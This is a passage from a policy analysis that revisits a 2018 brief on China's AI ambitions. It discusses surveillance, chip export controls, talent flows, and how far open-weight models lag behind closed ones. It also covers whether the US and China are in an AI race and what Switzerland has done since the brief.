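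Strong evidence supports the social control half of Heilmann's term. MERICS finds that genuine concern for AI ethics in China coexists with mass surveillance and ethnic profiling. According to McFaul and colleagues, iFlytek helped build the country's first mass system for recognising and monitoring voices, and played a key role in surveillance programmes in Xinjiang and Tibet. The PLA's requests include systems that recognise people by their faces or the way they walk, and tools to recover deleted data. The economic half is harder to support because Beijing coordinated the provinces' AI plans poorly.

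### Chips

Fischer wrote that China had made no breakthrough in the high-end chips used to train AI. According to Triolo and Goodrich, China had no serious competitor in graphics processors, the main chips for training, and the one Chinese graphics company with money from the national chip fund was working on technology at least ten years behind the best. Chinese planners hoped to overcome this disadvantage with new kinds of chips designed specifically for AI, a strategy they called "a sharp turn to overtake".

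The strategy had considerable success in chip design, as Huawei's specialised Ascend 910 showed. But American export controls then cut Huawei off from TSMC, which manufactured the chip. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, can make chips of roughly the generation that TSMC introduced in 2018. Because SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that its rivals use for finer circuits, it has to make these chips with older machines and more steps, which raises costs and produces more faulty chips.

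Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has a peak speed of about 800 TFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, little more than a third of the roughly 2,250 that Nvidia's B200 reaches. Huawei partly makes up for this by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of them and outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip system on paper, but uses nearly four times as much power. That is less of a problem in China, which has plenty of electricity.

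Quantity may be the bigger problem. In June 2025, a senior American official estimated that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. The official was responsible for export controls and had reason to present them as effective. But Moonshot's lack of computing capacity in July 2026 also suggests a shortage of Chinese chips, as does the PLA's interest in American-designed chips, which Probasco and colleagues found in its requests. Of Fischer's judgements about China's strengths and weaknesses, the one about chips has held up best.

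### Talent

China's other weakness was a shortage of experienced AI researchers, which Fischer called "severe". Ding put the number of AI experts at about 39,000 in China and 79,000 in the United States. Nearly half of the American experts had more than ten years' experience, compared with a quarter of the Chinese experts. Triolo and Goodrich saw teaching as a bottleneck, because fewer than a dozen Chinese universities offered advanced AI programmes, while many dozens did in the United States.

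A shortage of experienced researchers tends to shrink as younger ones gain experience, provided they stay. The think tank MacroPolo tracked this through researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, whom it treated as roughly the top 20% of the field.

| Share of top AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
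| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

The United States still led at the very top in 2022, when 57% of the best 2% of AI researchers worked there and only 12% worked in China. Conference papers are a less reliable measure of talent than they used to be, because the leading American companies publish less of their best work, so newer figures based on them would probably undercount those companies' researchers.

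DeepSeek shows how much China can now do with researchers trained at home. A 2025 study by Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote the company's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time in the United States. By 2026, the American bank JPMorganChase was listing China's "deep bench of AI engineering talent" among the country's strengths.

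Fischer predicted that restrictive American immigration policy would help Chinese companies recruit. The share of top researchers working in China did rise quickly, but there is little sign that established researchers left the United States in large numbers. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese researchers working at American institutions in 2019, and 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China seems to have gained mainly by training more people and keeping them.

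American policy could still have contributed by discouraging students from coming to the United States, but these figures cannot separate that effect from the pull of better jobs in China. In September 2025, the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, the main route by which American companies hire skilled workers from abroad. The fee tests Fischer's argument much more directly than any policy in force when she wrote, but its effect on where AI researchers choose to work will take years to measure.

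## The American lead, the idea of a race, and the advice to Switzerland

Fischer's third premise starts from an American lead in AI. She notes that the United States led in funding, AI companies, patents and citations, that most experienced researchers worked there, and that Nvidia and Google had an edge in the most powerful AI chips.

Such indicators can disagree because they measure different things. Funding shows how much investors will spend but not what the money produces. A company can patent an idea that never works, and Chinese local governments subsidised patent filings for years. Citations take time to build up, so they reflect research that is several years old. For example, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) put China's share of the world's AI patent filings at over 70%, while American work still dominated the most-cited papers.

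None of these figures measures how good a country's AI is. That was hard to measure in 2018, because a system that recognises faces and one that plays Go have no test in common. Current models can all be tested on the same tasks, so the comparison is now more direct.

### The gap in late 2026

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed models available to the public. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding the first day a closed model had reached Kimi's score on a broad index of AI tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had done so at the start of September.

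The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. It was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that customers could already use the model through Moonshot's paid service on 23 October, and counting from then would give 52 days. On another index from the same testing company, the model scored 55 at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

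Other measures show longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several from the research group's own tests, and the LessWrong forum post *How far behind are open models* separates public tests from private ones.

| What the measure covers | Source | Open-weight lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broad index, December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| Broad index, average for January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
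| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photos, September 2026 | Epoch AI | About 7 months |
| Public tests | *How far behind are open models* | 4–6 months |
| Private tests | *How far behind are open models* | 8–10 months |

Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests probably measure general ability more accurately. All the figures compare open models with closed ones rather than China with the United States, but the best open-weight models are Chinese. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The figures also leave out unreleased models, so the best American laboratories could be further ahead than they appear.

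The cybersecurity gap has the most direct bearing on national security. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published a joint assessment of the earlier Kimi K3. In one test, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a model receives a software vulnerability and has to develop a complete working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the analyst Chris McGuire cites this assessment against Moonshot's claim that the model was comparable to the best American ones.

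Epoch AI's cybersecurity figure is newer but still predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. It is based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that was half a year behind. Even so, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

### Is it a race?

A technology race needs at least two sides that want the same thing and speed up because of each other. Being first must also bring a decisive gain. Otherwise the slower side could save money by copying the faster one later, as China had done in many industries.

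The brief shows that China wanted to lead in AI, but not that the American government was pursuing the same goal, since Fischer complains that Washington had no vision for AI. If she was right, a race between the two governments was only a prospect in February 2018.

Her evidence that the two sides were accelerating each other is also weak. Washington was mostly trying to slow China down by blocking investment, and the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy came three years before the AI Plan.

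The brief assumes that being first in AI brings a decisive gain. The only direct statement of this assumption is Putin's remark about ruling the world. Fischer also repeats a popular description of AI as the "new electricity", which suggests the opposite, because many countries became rich through electricity without being first to use it.

The evidence for an American response is much better now than in 2018. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the source of some of the brief's indicators, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Fischer calls general AI. The Trump administration opened its 2025 action plan by declaring a race for global dominance.

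Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues that the idea of China racing to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote him and largely agree. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, a policy analysis from an Austrian institute, also rejects the description of a race.

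Much of the evidence comes from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors. China's AI Plus guidelines do not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. A serious state project would require pooling the country's computing power, which the government has not done. American companies, however, had reasons to talk about a race. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch.

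This is good evidence about the American debate but weaker evidence about Chinese intentions, because a secret programme would not appear in a five-year plan. Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China says and does in public. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer points out that Zhipu has raised only about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Chinese companies could be spending little because they lack money and chips rather than ambition.

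Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, his objection only partly applies to the brief. Fischer was writing about the wide use of narrow systems, and China's government did announce that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument undermines the later, more dramatic version of the race, in which one country wins permanently.

### Why a lead might matter

In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call the case for that version the "dominance doctrine". According to this doctrine, the first country to build AI that can do most AI research itself will improve its systems faster than anyone else, so even a small lead will keep growing. The country then uses these systems to develop weapons, until it can disable its opponents' defences with little loss to itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that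 a lead of a few months could be enough. He also thought a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and spend the time on safety.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that leads in AI do not last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. This is a strong argument against giving up safety rules for a temporary advantage. It is weaker against the dominance doctrine, whose supporters expect the gap to start growing only once AI automates research. The disagreement is about whether that will happen, and whether spying or copying would still let the other side catch up.

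Rendall and colleagues accept that superintelligence could bring a decisive advantage but argue that racing for it is a mistake. The United States might lose the race, the fear of losing might start a war, and either side might cut corners and lose control of the AI. They also doubt Aschenbrenner's plan to use the lead to work on safety, because it assumes that Washington would want to do so and that China would not attack first.

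A lead also matters for less dramatic reasons. If American models can find and exploit software flaws six months before downloadable models can, defenders have those six months to use them to fix the flaws. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) is more worried about dependence. Its November report compares Chinese open-weight models with Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which later cost billions of dollars to remove. The comparison is imperfect, since a company can run a downloaded model on its own machines and replace it far more easily than a mobile network. Neither argument depends on superintelligence, and both fit the kind of rivalry Fischer had in mind.

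### People, money, papers and software

Near the end of the brief, Fischer argues that governments will find AI hard to control because researchers and capital move between countries, laboratories publish their results, and software is intangible. The German version describes AI itself as intangible, while the English one limits this to AI's software. The English wording is better because AI also needs chips.

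Governments can restrict some of these movements. American visa rules affect where researchers work, and companies can stop publishing. Software has been harder to contain. Nobody can recall a model's weights after their release, and a rival can copy some of even a closed model's abilities by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to this kind of extraction. The committee wants tougher policy on China, which is a reason to treat its word "much" with some caution.

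The brief mentions a bill called the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), which Trump signed in August 2018. Until then, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States could review only deals that might give a foreigner control of an American business. FIRRMA let it also review smaller investments in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor would get something such as a board seat or access to technical secrets. The full rules took effect in February 2020.

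FIRRMA is narrower than the brief suggests. Its definition of critical technology relies largely on export control lists, which leave out a lot of ordinary AI software. It is hard to credit the law with the fall in Chinese investment. The research firm Rhodium Group found that Chinese direct investment in the United States dropped from about $46 billion in 2016 to about $5 billion in 2018, mostly before the new rules applied. Beijing also had its own limits on money leaving the country. In January 2025 the United States began to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology.

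### The chip controls

China is short of advanced chips, but the brief does not draw the obvious conclusion that the United States could stop selling them to China. Chips are physical goods that only a few companies can make, so they are much easier to control than software. The defence act that contained FIRRMA also included a new export control law, which became the legal basis for stopping such sales.

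*US-China “Tech Decoupling”* (Fischer, 2022) noted the first restrictions on high-end processors from Nvidia and AMD in September 2022. Much broader rules followed on 7 October. They restricted equipment for making advanced chips, as well as chips that exceeded a certain computing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, as Nvidia's A100 did.

Nvidia quickly got around the limit by keeping the A100's computing speed, cutting its connection to 400 gigabytes a second, and selling the result in China as the A800. It did the same with its next chip, the H100, which became the H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 the US government dropped the connection test and blocked both chips, so Nvidia designed the much slower H20, at about 148 TFLOPS.

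The policy has since become less consistent. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and then agreed to take 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25% share. The H200 runs at about 990 TFLOPS, more than six times as fast as the H20 and faster than Huawei's Ascend 910C. The permission did not include Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still cited the conditional H200 sales as a sign that the United States was not consistently racing.

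The reversal makes more sense given what each administration thought winning meant. According to Transformer, Biden's advisers worried that whoever built AGI first would dominate permanently, which made every chip sold to China a risk. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close and wanted the world to run on American technology. On that view, selling Nvidia chips to Chinese companies takes customers from Huawei. Chips had also become something to bargain with. Zhang (2026), writing before that year's summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, expected chips and AI models to matter more in the negotiations than tariffs or Taiwan.

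Fischer foresaw one obstacle to export controls when she wrote that China's market was increasingly attractive to foreign technology companies. Nvidia, one such company, has called the controls "misguided".

### Did the controls slow China?

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed with unlimited chips, so the evidence is indirect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip ban, not money. This is fairly credible because he had no reason to flatter American policy. Moonshot's halt to new subscriptions in July 2026 also suggests a shortage, although popular American services have run short of capacity too.

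The gap did not grow, though it should have if the controls had seriously held back China's best models. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. But Epoch AI's average gap rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

A small gap does not prove that the controls failed. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, which suggests poor enforcement as much as a poor policy. If Chinese developers also learned a good deal from American models, their scores overstate what they could do alone.

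Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. DeepSeek did find ways to train good models with fewer chips, but it published many of these methods, and American companies could use them with far more chips. Most plausibly, the controls have limited how much AI China can run more than how good its best models are.

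The controls could also hurt the country that imposes them. Fischer warned in 2022 that American companies would have less to spend on research if they lost Chinese customers, and cited a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that research spending could fall by up to $12 billion. That figure assumes American chip companies lose the whole Chinese market, and the Chamber represents companies that sell there. Nvidia, the leading supplier, has had no shortage of money for research, since its revenue has grown many times over since 2022.

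### The advice to Switzerland

The brief's only recommendations are in a box on Switzerland. Fischer wants Swiss politicians to start a discussion with the public and other interested groups about safe and ethical AI, and wants universities and companies to reflect it in their teaching and business practices. She also calls for an investigation of how Switzerland strengthens other countries' civil and military resources by training foreign AI researchers, accepting foreign investment and transferring technology. In the English version, the investigation should confirm that these effects are compatible with Swiss values and interests. In the German version, Fischer asks whether they are, which makes more sense for an investigation.

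The call for an investigation follows from the brief's account of military-civil fusion. If civilian knowledge flows easily to the PLA, an engineer trained in Zurich could end up helping it. Fischer does not say what Switzerland should do if the investigation finds a problem.

Switzerland has since acted on most of these subjects, though probably not because of the brief. A member of parliament proposed investment screening the month the brief came out, after the state-owned ChemChina had bought the Swiss agricultural company Syngenta. The law that parliament passed in December 2025 applies only to foreign state-controlled buyers in sensitive sectors, so it would not cover many of the nominally private companies that make military-civil fusion difficult to assess.

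ETH Zurich tightened its checks on foreign applicants in late 2024. It considers their country, previous university, field and source of funding, and can reject someone if the risk of breaking export control law is too high. Chinese students protested that this was discrimination. The checks give the university some control over the movement of knowledge, but they also turn away people who may have done nothing wrong.

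On safe and ethical AI, the Swiss government decided in February 2025 to adopt the Council of Europe's AI convention instead of copying the EU's AI Act. The convention excludes national defence, so it does little to address the military uses that worried Fischer.

ETH and its sister university in Lausanne also built a language model, Apertus, which they released in September 2025 with its weights, training data and code. This is a good way to support public scrutiny of AI. It also lets any foreign army download the results of Swiss research, which is hard to reconcile with careful checks on foreign students.

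By 2022 Fischer was advising Switzerland on how to handle the rivalry. She proposed listing strategic technologies to guide a review of supply chains, and raising awareness of illicit transfers of know-how. Her most original idea was for Switzerland to become a "tech intermediary", hosting joint American and Chinese projects on problems such as food, water and renewable energy. These subjects are less sensitive than AI, but the methods used in them can often serve other purposes, so Switzerland would still need to guard against illicit transfers.

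So far Switzerland has mostly hosted talks. The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the city is due to host the next global AI summit in 2027. Switzerland has also been drawn into the dispute over chips, despite its neutrality. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on AI chip sales to most of the world and exempted 18 partners, including Germany and France but not Switzerland. The Trump administration dropped the limits in May 2025, before they applied.
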